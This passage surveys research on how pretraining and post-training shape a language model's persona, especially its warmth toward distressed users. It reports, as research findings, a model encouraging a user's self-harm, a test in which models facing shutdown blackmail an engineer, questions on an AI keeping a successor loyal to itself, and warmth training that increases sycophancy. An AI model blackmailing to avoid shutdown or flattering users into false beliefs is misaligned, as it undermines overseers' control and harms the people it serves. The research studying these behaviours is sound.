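Working trait vectors existed after 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion of OLMo 3's 6 trillion tokens. They may have formed sooner, but the method couldn't find them in earlier checkpoints, which didn't write well enough for it to work. The vector for evil reached nearly its full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. In Apertus, an open multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, vectors were present at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

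The early vectors only roughly matched the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. But adding an early vector to the finished OLMo 3 assistant still produced the trait, so post-training had not replaced the representation.

Post-training changed how strongly the vectors worked. Training on example conversations came first and weakened only the impolite vector. Preference training then weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training adjusts how strongly it is expressed.

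That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. The experiment shows how far researchers can push a model towards a trait, which may differ from how the model behaves without that push. The ability to write an evil or kind Alex doesn't show that a base model is itself evil or kind. Warmth also wasn't one of the four traits tested. Preference training weakened two traits that developers try to discourage, so it might well strengthen a trait that raters enjoy. This is one possible origin of the template that finished assistants follow when they comfort people.

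The study's most useful evidence on genre comes from a smaller experiment, in which the researchers extracted the evil vector separately from descriptions of Alex, dialogues with him, and narration about him. Each vector also worked on the other two forms. The vector from narration raised the evil score in dialogue by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the vector from dialogue, although scores varied so much between replies that the difference may mean little. A persona vector, like an emotion vector, evidently does not clearly show which form of text it came from.

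The early formation of a vector for warmth also doesn't point to any particular genre as its source, because the first 13 billion tokens of a shuffled corpus contain every genre in about its usual proportion. If Literature crossed with Creative Writing makes up 2.2% of them, the model has already trained on nearly 300 million tokens of it. A developer could test whether these tokens matter by holding back all fiction for the first few per cent of training. If the vector then formed late or pointed in a different direction, there would be stronger evidence that fiction had shaped it.

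### The human roles closest to the Assistant

If post-training selects a character, it makes sense to ask which other characters are similar to it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor and ghost. They averaged each model's internal activity to get a vector for each role, then looked for the main ways the vectors differed.

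In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction with characters such as bards, tricksters and ghosts at one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end. The researchers define the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activity minus the average over all the roles, which gives a very similar direction.

Lu and colleagues then tested how the axis affects models without post-training. They took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the base versions, and had these complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The more strongly they steered towards the Assistant, the more often the completions described supportive and professional work, including that of therapists and consultants (Anthropic's summary of the research adds coaches). The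 speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often, and claimed a religious or spiritual purpose less often. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters and only later becomes an AI.

This is the best evidence so far about who the Assistant resembles, and it suggests professional helpers, which is more specific than "characters in novels". It also fits the resemblance between psychology graduates' replies and the models' template. Advice columns and practitioners' web pages may therefore deserve as much attention as fiction.

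The prompt openings may have produced some of this result. Almost anyone who completes "My job is to" will name an occupation, so the method was much more likely to find a therapist than a grandmother or a loyal friend. The axis also came from models that had already been through later training. Adding it to a base model shows what the direction represents in that model, but not that the model would respond in a therapist's voice if a bereaved user wrote to it.

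In Qwen 3 32B, a dimension separate from the axis runs from caregivers, counsellors and healers to hackers, spies and saboteurs, with the default Assistant somewhere between them, so the axis isn't a measure of tenderness either. The finished models also differed in character. The traits closest to Llama's Assistant included "supportive" and "patient", while Gemma's was closer to "calm" and "methodical". Either pretraining or post-training could have caused that difference, since each company has its own methods for both.

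Long emotional conversations make this separation harder. Lu and colleagues had other models play users who wanted help with code, writing or emotional problems, or who wanted to discuss the nature of AI. All three models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis in coding conversations but moved well away from it in conversations resembling therapy. The content of a user's message strongly predicted where the model's next reply would fall on the axis, but only weakly predicted how far it would be from the previous reply. In one case, Llama gradually took on the role of a distressed user's romantic partner and eventually encouraged the user's thoughts of self-harm.

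Post-training seems to keep a model in the Assistant persona least reliably in the conversations where comfort matters most. The first reply to a grieving user and the fifteenth may therefore come from rather different characters, with different origins in the training text. A tracing study that uses only single messages would miss this difference.

The subject of a conversation can also affect how a model behaves. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) had three finished models play investigation games with the same choices but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. Over 1,890 sessions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in how the models gathered information as their assigned personalities did. The models talked to people most in the disease story, although two of the three tended to be less successful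 when they talked more. The researchers attribute these habits to pretraining, where medical writing is full of consultations, but they didn't examine training text or base models. If they are right, a message about a death may lead a model to follow the conventions of writing about death, whatever character post-training has given it.

### Behaviour that base models mostly lack

So far the internal evidence favours pretraining. Evidence about behaviour is less favourable, at least for two traits related to comfort.

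The first is sycophancy. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026) studied whether a cue in the prompt can make a model change its answer. Four of the five base models changed their answers in response to a cue only 0.2% to 4% as often as their post-trained counterparts. The base models had a faint trace of the direction that represents the bias. Post-training made it three to five times as strong and caused it to drive behaviour.

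This result can be consistent with that of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found a working sycophancy vector very early in pretraining. They asked base models to write a sycophantic character, whereas the later study observed whether base models' own answers were swayed. A model may be able to portray a flatterer without being inclined to flatter, and post-training may connect the ability to the inclination. If the same holds for comfort, finding a vector for warmth in a base model would show that the model can portray a warm character, but post-training would still be needed to make the Assistant that character. A simpler possible explanation is that base models respond less to anything a prompt asks of them, which would make them look both less sycophantic and less comforting.

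The second trait is a model's tendency to express distress of its own. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) found that finished Gemma models do this much more than other families. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, however, were about equally prone to it, and post-training made Gemma substantially more so. Expressing distress is different from responding to someone else's, but the result is still a reason not to attribute differences between finished assistants to their pretraining corpora. Three similar base models can become assistants with quite different emotional habits.

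### Crossing two base models with two kinds of post-training

To separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, researchers need to vary the two stages independently. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this for 32 cognitive biases, training two base models on each of two instruction datasets and comparing the four resulting models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, so the biases came mainly from pretraining, with some influence from fine-tuning.

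That design separates the effects of the training stages but not those of the genres, because two existing base models differ in many ways, including their web crawls and size. To study fiction, researchers would need to train both base models themselves, on corpora that match except that one has no fiction. The two kinds of post-training should also differ in only one respect. A "plain" version would teach the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions, using examples with no emotional content. A "supportive" version would add conversations with people in distress and reward warm replies.

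Suppose judges score the replies out of 100. All the numbers here are invented.

| Pretraining | Before post-training | After plain post-training | After supportive post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fiction | 30 | 45 | 80 |
| Without fiction | 20 | 36 | 78 |
| Effect of fiction | 10 | 9 | 2 |

Fiction adds 10 points to the base model's score and 2 points to the supportive Assistant's. The first figure is the relevant one for what a base model learns from novels, while the second is more useful for judging whether users would notice if novels were left out of pretraining.

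The middle column helps distinguish between the two views of warmth. If post-training mainly selects a kind character that already exists, plain post-training should raise the scores a lot. Here it adds only 15 points to the model with fiction, and supportive examples add another 35, so these numbers would favour the view that developers train warmth in. Scores of 75 and 66 after plain post-training would have favoured the selection view.

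The table doesn't support a single split of the credit between pretraining and later training, because the effect of each stage depends on the other. Supportive examples add 35 points to the score of the model pretrained with fiction (80 − 45) and 42 points to the score of the model pretrained without it (78 − 36). They make up for most of what the missing fiction would have taught, since fiction adds 9 points without supportive examples (45 − 36) but only 2 points with them (80 − 78). Reporting only fiction's average effect over the two kinds of post-training, 5.5 points, would hide this difference.

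The effect might also shrink just because scores near the top of a scale have less room to differ. Comparing odds can test this if the score is the percentage of replies that judges call supportive. Before post-training, the odds of a supportive reply are 30 to 70 with fiction and 20 to 80 without it, so fiction multiplies the odds by about 1.7. After supportive post-training, the odds with fiction are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. If fiction still multiplied the odds by 1.7, the odds without it would be about 2.3 to 1, a score of 70. The actual score is 78, so the model without fiction has caught up by more than the limit of the scale would explain.

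The model trained without fiction may have caught up only on what the test measures. Supportive post-training could teach both models the same template, so their single replies would score similarly even if one model understood the person better. The researchers should therefore include situations that the training examples don't cover, and conversations long enough for the models to drift away from the Assistant persona. They should also repeat the supportive stage with fewer examples. If the model with fiction reached a score of 78 after a thousand conversations and the other needed ten thousand, fiction would have made warmth much easier to teach, even though the final scores were nearly the same.

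Chance also affects these estimates. If each effect of fiction had a standard error of 0.8 points, as in the earlier example, the fall from 10 points to 2 would be clear, but the remaining 2-point effect would be less certain because it is only 2.5 times its standard error.

The base model's score, in the first column, is the hardest to measure fairly because researchers have to write a dialogue for the model to continue, and their wording affects the score. They could use several set-ups, including a forum thread and a conversation between friends, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten supportive and dismissive replies. Midtraining should come after this first measurement and be identical for both models.

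Both corpora should also leave out text by and about chatbots. The simplest way is to exclude web pages published after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Otherwise both base models could learn how to comfort people from text written by older assistants, and removing fiction would seem to matter less than it does. This problem will grow as assistants write more of the web. Alibaba has already used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining text for its Qwen2.5 models and to write some of it.

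## Which story characters pass their traits to an assistant

*Story Imprinting* (September 2026) trained models on stories written for the study, whose contents were therefore known, and examined how the Assistant changed. All the characters are human. One experiment concerns helpers who like or dislike comforting people, so it is closer to the reply about the dog than most of the evidence so far.

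### Dialogue first, narration second

Each story is about 500 to 1,000 words long and usually shows one person asking another for help. The researchers had a language model write the conversation, then had a model add narration around the spoken lines. This let them narrate the same pool of conversations in different ways, so the helpers give the same kind of advice in every version and only the description of them changes.

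The researchers turned each story into a training example in which a user asks for a story, without mentioning the trait under study, and the Assistant replies with the whole text. They fine-tuned two finished models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, on several thousand examples at a time. Then they tested the Assistant on questions and conversations unrelated to stories.

### Helpers who would rather not comfort anyone

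In the preference experiment, half of the tasks involve spreadsheets and half involve emotional support. In one support scenario, a 14-year-old dog dies at the emergency vet after a sudden seizure. The helper is competent at both kinds of task and never mentions a preference.

Only the narration reveals the helper's preference. A helper who likes the task might pull the materials closer or start speaking faster, and one who dislikes it might tense for a moment. Two other models checked every story, and the researchers discarded any in which either found a phrase naming the preference, such as "the particular satisfaction of matching a tool to its task". A sentence like "Her grip tightened on the pen, knuckles pale" was allowed.

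The researchers built three sets of 4,000 stories and trained Kimi-K2.6 on each set four times. They then asked the model whether it would prefer a spreadsheet task, such as helping someone format a table, or an emotional support task, such as helping someone cope with losing their job. They used 20 tasks of each kind, tried all 400 pairs in both orders, and averaged the probability the model gave the spreadsheet task. They also tried tasks that were not in the stories, such as solving a hard Sudoku or picking a romance novel to suit someone's mood.

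| Training stories | Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Chooses logic puzzles over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helpers like spreadsheets, dislike emotional support | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers like emotional support, dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Body language alone made a difference of 50 percentage points on the original tasks. The Assistant can't have been repeating a stated preference, because no character ever states one. The model had to infer an attitude from cues such as a tightened grip and then express it as an explicit choice.

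On the new tasks, stories about reluctant comforters moved the model 25 points towards logic puzzles compared with neutral stories, while stories about willing comforters moved it only 4 points towards comforting media. The gap between the two sets of stories was smaller in two other comparisons, at 13 points for investing over celebrations and gifts, and 17 points for tabletop games over heartfelt writing.

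GPT-4.1 gave a similar but less clear result. It chose spreadsheets 67% of the time after the stories whose helpers liked them and 19% after the opposite stories. However, the original GPT-4.1 chose spreadsheets only 24% of the time, and neutral stories also moved it substantially towards emotional support, so the stories about willing comforters may have added little. The researchers did not investigate why.

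They also repeated the experiment with Latin and botany in place of spreadsheets and support. For Kimi-K2.6, the gap between the two sets of stories was 59 points on Latin versus botany, 56 on ancient Greek versus zoology, and only 15 on linguistics versus geology. Preferences evidently spread to related tasks, but the effect weakens as the tasks become less similar.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this result to comfort. Every helper who likes giving emotional support also dislikes spreadsheets, so it isn't clear which attitude caused the result. Separate sets of stories for each attitude would settle that. More seriously, the experiment measured the model's stated preference, not the quality of its support. The reluctant helpers in the stories still comfort people well, so a model that learned exactly what they do would choose the spreadsheet but still write a good condolence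 if asked.

### Bees, crows and characters like the Assistant

The preference stories have only one type of helper, so they can't show whether some characters influence the Assistant more than others. To compare characters, the researchers gave each type a different pointless habit. In one set of stories, a friendly and useful helper brings up bees whenever the other person forbids something. In another, a dismissive helper brings up crows in the same situation.

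An assistant has no reason to mention bees when asked for a barbecue menu without hot dogs, so if it does, the habit must have come from the stories about friendly helpers. Such a habit is called a tracer. Models were also trained with the animals swapped, in case one animal was easier to learn than the other.

Each training set had 8,000 stories, or about 5.5 million tokens, divided equally between the two types of character. Half of the stories contained no trigger and no animals. Another model then played a user who wanted help with something ordinary, such as bathroom tiles or a new puppy, and forbade something after two turns.

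Kimi-K2.6 picked up the friendly helper's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10%. It also picked up the friendly helper's habit more often than that of each of four other characters: a sarcastic but useful helper, a saboteur who sounds friendly but gives harmful advice, a peer who works through the problem with the other person, and a polite person asking for help. The gap was smallest with the person asking for help, at about 30% to 20%. This pattern, in which the Assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it, is called the affinity effect.

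The model had also learned the other characters' habits. When a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) told it to be dismissive, it mostly produced the dismissive character's animal instead. Another test used a character who was sarcastic, wrote in numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. The researchers added these features to the system prompt one at a time, and once two were included, the model showed this character's habit more often than the ordinary helper's. If the model had only linked the word "don't" to an animal, it would not have switched animals when its manner changed.

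The size of the gaps is harder to interpret because dismissive characters also say less. In the two sample stories the researchers printed for these types, the friendly helper brings up crows six times and the dismissive one brings up bees only twice. If these stories are typical, the model saw many more examples of the friendly helper's habit. That could account for part of the difference between 50% and 10%, but the switch under a dismissive prompt shows that it isn't the whole explanation.

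### The same effect in a base model

The affinity effect might depend on post-training, which makes the Assistant consistently helpful. To check, the researchers trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, on the same stories, formatted as plain documents rather than chats. They then gave it sample dialogues to continue. Some featured a helpful and honest AI assistant, and others featured Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television.

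The helpful persona picked up more from the friendly helper in all five pairings. Fred picked up more from the dismissive and sarcastic characters than from the friendly helper, but more from the friendly helper than from the peer or the person seeking help. The effect therefore doesn't require an existing Assistant, which makes it more relevant to pretraining, where a model learns about characters from documents before it has a fixed character of its own.

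### A sweatshirt from Yale

The most tightly controlled experiment concerns a trait unrelated to kindness. The researchers wrote stories in which the helper owns a university mug or sweatshirt, leaving the university's name blank. They then filled in Harvard or Cambridge in some stories and Wichita State or Middle Tennessee State in others. Swapping the names produced a second training set with otherwise identical stories, so neither group of characters could have said more about its animal.

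After this training, GPT-4.1 showed the habit of the helpers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the habit of the other helpers in 21.7%. The elite helpers' habit was more common in all six combinations of animals and prose styles tested, but the gap ranged from 3 to 28 points. Kimi-K2.6 showed a large gap under two training settings and almost none under a third (26.5% versus 23.3%), so the size of the effect depends heavily on the setup.

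Opinions also transferred. In another set of stories, the characters argued about whether to prioritise future generations or people alive today. GPT-4.1 favoured future generations in 55% of its answers when the elite characters had defended that view, and in 21% when they had defended the opposite view.

The researchers suggest that the Assistant may happen to resemble graduates of elite universities because it is an expert on many technical subjects, or that post-training may have favoured this self-image because it improved performance. Alternatively, the model might give more weight to prestigious people, but the researchers doubt this because an earlier study found that a source's credibility had little effect on what models came to believe. However, that study used a different kind of training data.

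Whatever the reason, a character's influence on the Assistant evidently depends on more than the trait being passed on. If someone chose stories only for their characters' kindness, those characters might have little influence because they differ from the Assistant in some way that nobody thought to check.

### Tension with the persona selection model

These results are hard to explain with the persona selection model, under which training examples are evidence about which character the Assistant is. *Story Imprinting* gives two reasons. The stories are in the third person and about other people, so they provide no direct evidence about the Assistant. Pretraining text is also unlikely to include a character who habitually mentions bees when someone forbids something, so training can't simply have selected that character.

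The researchers propose a different description, based on the model's internal state just after the trigger in the stories. This state, *L*, comes before talk of bees. The model's state in a chat is somewhat different, but the more similar it is to *L*, the more likely the model is to talk about bees. Whether the text is a story about humans or a chat with an AI seems to have little effect on this similarity, while the character's earlier conduct has a large effect.

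This account fits the results, but the researchers don't specify how to calculate the similarity, so for now it explains which characters were influential only after the fact. It would become a prediction if someone measured the similarity before training. For example, researchers could use the role vectors of Lu and colleagues to measure how close each story character is to the Assistant inside the model, then check whether the closest characters pass on the most traits.

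Marks and colleagues wrote seven months before the story experiments and don't seem to have published a reply. Their theory has some room for the results, since it doesn't rule out learning new things after pretraining. A defender could say that the stories changed the model's idea of how helpful people behave, and that the Assistant changed too because it is one of those people. *Story Imprinting* makes nearly the same claim when it describes the model as learning a general association between helpful characters and a habit. The conflict would then be mainly about the word "selection", because the training added a habit to a type of character instead of choosing among existing ones.

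Marks and colleagues also report a case in which influence seems to run the other way, from the Assistant to other speakers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. Claude completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of this test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. One explanation they offer is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits spread to text in other voices. If that happens, it is less surprising that other characters' traits can spread to the Assistant.

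### Who shows care, and in what kind of text

The affinity effect suggests that who shows care in a text may matter more than whether the text is fiction, memoir or forum dialogue. A novel might contain both a patient nurse and a charming drunk who is kind to his friends. If the effect also operates in pretraining, the nurse's way of consoling people would influence the Assistant more than the drunk's. A similar nurse in a memoir or a support thread might influence it just as much. Genres would then differ mainly in how many such people they contain.

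Peers in the stories passed their traits to the assistant less than helpers did. This would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that the Assistant resembles therapists and consultants. It might also help explain why assistants don't comfort people as Redditors do, since someone who answers a post by describing their own divorce is closer to a peer than to a professional helper. Developers' reluctance to let models invent personal experiences is still a simpler explanation.

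The characters may not need to be AIs, either. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs didn't influence the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans. *Story Imprinting* also notes that when Grosse and colleagues traced the reply about being shut down to passages in the training text, one of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

The form of a text could still matter, because the preference experiment worked entirely through narration. Novels and memoirs often describe how people look and move while they help each other, whereas a forum reply usually contains only what the helper wrote. A novel could therefore teach a model that a kind person is glad to be asked for help, or secretly resents it, which a forum thread rarely does. The study can't show how much this matters, since all of its stories have the same form.

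### From a few thousand stories to a whole corpus

The stories also differ from pretraining text in ways that probably exaggerate their influence. They are synthetic and have little plot, and the ones about universities each mention the university about five times. In most of the experiments, the Assistant produces the story as a reply to a user, so training acts directly on the Assistant's output. The base-model experiment avoids that problem, but the transfer there weakened substantially when the researchers mixed in text resembling a pretraining corpus.

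That weakening matters because 5.5 million tokens is only about a millionth of OLMo 3's pretraining data. Simple habits did survive when the researchers diluted the stories with ordinary chat data, and in a separate experiment the Assistant learned to give harmful advice after an insult even when fewer than 2% of the stories showed a character doing so. But in both cases the stories came after pretraining, when nothing else in training contradicted them.

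Comfort is also harder to trace than talk of bees, which only one type of character mentioned. In real text, all sorts of characters console people, so adding a few thousand kind nurses might change very little, even if the Assistant does learn from characters like them.

The same method could test the hypothesis about genre. Researchers could take one pool of conversations in which someone consoles a bereaved friend, and write each as a short story, a memoir by the bereaved person, and a forum thread. The helper would be courteous and attentive in half of the conversations and cold and dismissive in the other half, which makes six sets of text. Researchers would match the sets for length and for the number of times the helper speaks. They would then mix each set into ordinary text, train a separate copy of the same base model on each mixture, and give all six copies identical post-training.

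People would then rate how well each model supports someone in distress. If character matters more than genre, replacing the cold helper with the attentive one should raise the ratings more than turning a forum thread into a story does. If the attentive helper has a much larger effect in stories than in threads, narration probably adds to the effect of the dialogue.

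## Choosing data to build a supportive character

A team can test whether different training text makes a model more supportive without knowing where existing models got their warmth. It changes the text, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the model improves. The four main methods are changing the mix of genres in pretraining, adding synthetic documents, fine-tuning on support conversations, and training on a written description of a character. Only the research on support conversations measured support. Research on the other methods measured alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, for instance by not deceiving them. It shows which kinds of text can change a model's character, but not whether the same methods would make that character kinder.

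### Changing the mix of pretraining text

The closest test of reweighting varied the amount of text about AI in the training data, rather than the number of novels or memoirs. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed text that discusses AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with more of the remaining text. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus model-written documents about AIs that behave well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

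The models then answered 4,174 questions that each offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of these questions. The rest test whether the documents' effect extends to situations they don't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

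| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding a small amount of good text did far more than removing a large amount of mixed text. Tice and colleagues point out that their positive documents often show an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it, while the model trained without text about AI has barely encountered such situations. Similarly, a model never trained on cruel replies to mourners may be worse at avoiding them, so a team building a supportive model should probably add good examples before it removes hostile text.

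The main argument against starting with the pretraining mix is the compute it requires. Each of these models took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so few teams could try many mixes. Selecting text by genre is also imprecise, since doubling the share of forum text would add insults as well as consolation. The main argument in favour is that people wrote this text for one another, so a model that learns support from it is less likely to copy an earlier assistant's template.

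### Adding synthetic documents and stories

A team can train an existing base model further on synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues continued training their ordinary model on one billion tokens, half of them from new documents about well-behaved AIs and half repeated from the earlier mix. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. If every token required the same compute, the extra billion would take about 36 chip-hours, compared with 20,000 for a full run, so a team could test dozens of document sets with less compute than one full run.

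The effect also persisted after post-training. The researchers trained every model on the same set of about two million example conversations, then did preference training, but used no reinforcement learning. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AIs throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Average scores on seven tests of general ability were two to four percentage points lower with the documents, though some of that loss could be chance because each condition had only one training run.

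Documents about AIs that refuse to seize power barely changed the models' scores on the Big Five personality traits, which include agreeableness. Such text evidently doesn't make a model gentler in general, so a team that wants a supportive character would need documents about support.

Those documents could be fiction, but the evidence on fiction conflicts. Tice and colleagues tried two sets of stories. For the first, they rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind AI, giving Huckleberry Finn, for example, a steadfast AI companion. The second contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity. Both sets worked much worse than the factual-style documents.

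Anthropic had more success with stories. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. They then gave the model a light round of ordinary chat training. In a test where a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

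About 12,000 of those stories come close to the subject of support. They show an AI with good "mental health" that sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. The narration describes what the AI feels and why it acts. Many of the stories are about ordinary but difficult conversations with users, and none is about blackmail. Adding them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content was necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

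The length and focus of the stories may explain the conflict. The rewritten novels averaged about 169,000 tokens each, so the AI companion's conduct made up only a small part of what the model learned to predict. The stories about mental health averaged about 2,500 tokens and focused on the AI's reasons. The two teams also used different models and tests, and the documents that outperformed fiction in the first study closely resembled the test questions. A team writing stories about support should keep them short, make the helper the main character, and explain her choices, such as why she asks about someone's dog before she mentions paperwork. The helper should also resemble the Assistant because of the affinity effect.

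These gains also lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to several versions of a small Claude model, and those trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage over the one that wasn't. The tests covered blackmail, sabotage, knowledge of the constitution and general conduct, but none measured how well a model comforts people.

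### Fine-tuning on support conversations

Training on support conversations teaches a model the behaviour directly, in the format users will meet, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. In *The Pursuit of Empathy*, BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight small models, with 0.5 to 5 billion parameters, to respond to people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Their dataset has 10,000 exchanges, each with one message and one reply, covering 500 invented people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies, and a clinical psychologist specialising in trauma reviewed the material.

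For each model, 116 people rated the empathy of the original and fine-tuned versions in six scenarios. The fine-tuned version was rated more empathetic in 22 of the 48 comparisons, and the original in 26. A split like that would often occur by chance. These counts don't support the paper's claim that fine-tuning generally improves perceived empathy. BN and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may have learned to affirm everything, at the expense of subtler replies.

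Claude's own replies won 72 of 96 comparisons with the small models, which the researchers interpret as a possible "empathy ceiling" for models of this size. The gap could also be because the fine-tuned models were learning to imitate Claude, which made them unlikely to overtake it. The researchers also screened raters partly by whether they agreed with a language model's ratings, which may have favoured replies like Claude's. And the smallest model, a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters, sometimes matched or beat Claude, so size alone can't explain the gap.

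A more elaborate method gave larger gains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, trained Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, in three steps:

1. They continued pretraining on ESConv, the collection of conversations with trained supporters. Before each conversation they inserted a summary of the facts, what the person needs, how the person sees the situation, and what they therefore feel. This follows appraisal theory, which holds that feelings depend on how someone evaluates an event. Losing a job may frighten one person and relieve another.
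2. They fine-tuned the model on examples in which a stronger model worked through the same points, chose a strategy and then replied.
3. They used reinforcement learning in conversations with a simulated user. After each reply, the model predicted how the user's needs and feelings would change. A judge model scored those predictions as well as the reliability of the replies and the user's emotional course over the conversation.

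The score for empathic appropriateness rose from 3.84 to 4.92 in everyday emotional conversations, from 3.57 to 4.59 in medical conversations, and from 3.41 to 3.71 in technical support. In the emotional conversations, ordinary fine-tuning reached only 4.07, slightly less than the 4.10 that the model scored without fine-tuning when a prompt asked for the same structured reasoning. A team should therefore try a good prompt before fine-tuning.

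The result doesn't show how much ESConv contributed, since it was one of several ingredients. Zhang and colleagues also tested the model in role-play much like its training role-play, with scenarios from some of the same datasets, so its advantage may be smaller with real people.

Fine-tuning of this kind needs only a few chips, and a team can repeat it quickly, but its effects are less certain to last. Developers usually do it near the end of training, and if they then train the model on programming or tool use, they will have to check whether it still responds supportively.

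### Training on a written character

A team can describe the character it wants and have models generate the training text, instead of collecting examples of support. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one such recipe. The researchers start with a written constitution and fine-tune a model on synthetic documents that describe the constitution's rules in many settings. Next, they generate questions that one of the rules applies to, and a model answers them with the constitution in its context. They discard answers whose wording or reasoning conflicts with the constitution. Then they train on the remaining questions and answers with the constitution removed, so the model learns to follow it without seeing it. Adding mathematics and programming problems helps preserve other abilities. Finally, they run 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a judge model scores new answers against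 the constitution.

A constitution for a supportive character might describe a helper that acknowledges the user's feelings before offering advice, doesn't invent experiences of its own, and objects to plans that will hurt the user.

The quality of the replies seems to matter more than their number. Kutasov and colleagues compared training sets on three tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail, sabotage or frame someone:

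| Training set | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with reasoning about values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger version of the set with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last set, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the conversations look very different from the tests. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the tests. After drafting each reply, Claude reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. This step was critical, since misconduct was 19% without it.

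This is encouraging for support, because good support is also thoughtful advice to someone in difficulty. It suggests writing a few thousand excellent replies that explain their reasons, rather than hundreds of thousands of adequate ones. But a model can learn to avoid blackmail from a clear principle, while knowing whether a grieving person wants silence or a question depends more on judgement, and no result here shows that a constitution can teach that judgement.

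Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model could describe Claude's values more accurately than its own. Even after training on good replies, it answered "what does Claude think?" differently from "what do you think?". A team should therefore test how its model treats people, since a model that can describe kind behavior may not behave that way itself.

### What training for warmth can cost

The best-known warning comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o make the replies warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

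The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The paper's summary speaks of increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but its main analysis puts the average at 7.4. The gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user said:

| User's message | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 points |
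| Question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and a false belief | 11 points |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The harm is therefore greatest in the conversations where a team would want warmth. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly did not show it, since only the smallest model scored much lower on them.

The training replies contained the same facts as before, so the models hadn't learned new falsehoods. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind. A model that learned this link from human text may become less willing to contradict people when training makes it warmer. Raters in preference training may also have rewarded warmth over correctness. Attribution suits the first explanation because researchers could search a corpus for documents that make a model both more comforting and more likely to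 agree with false claims.

To check that fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower.

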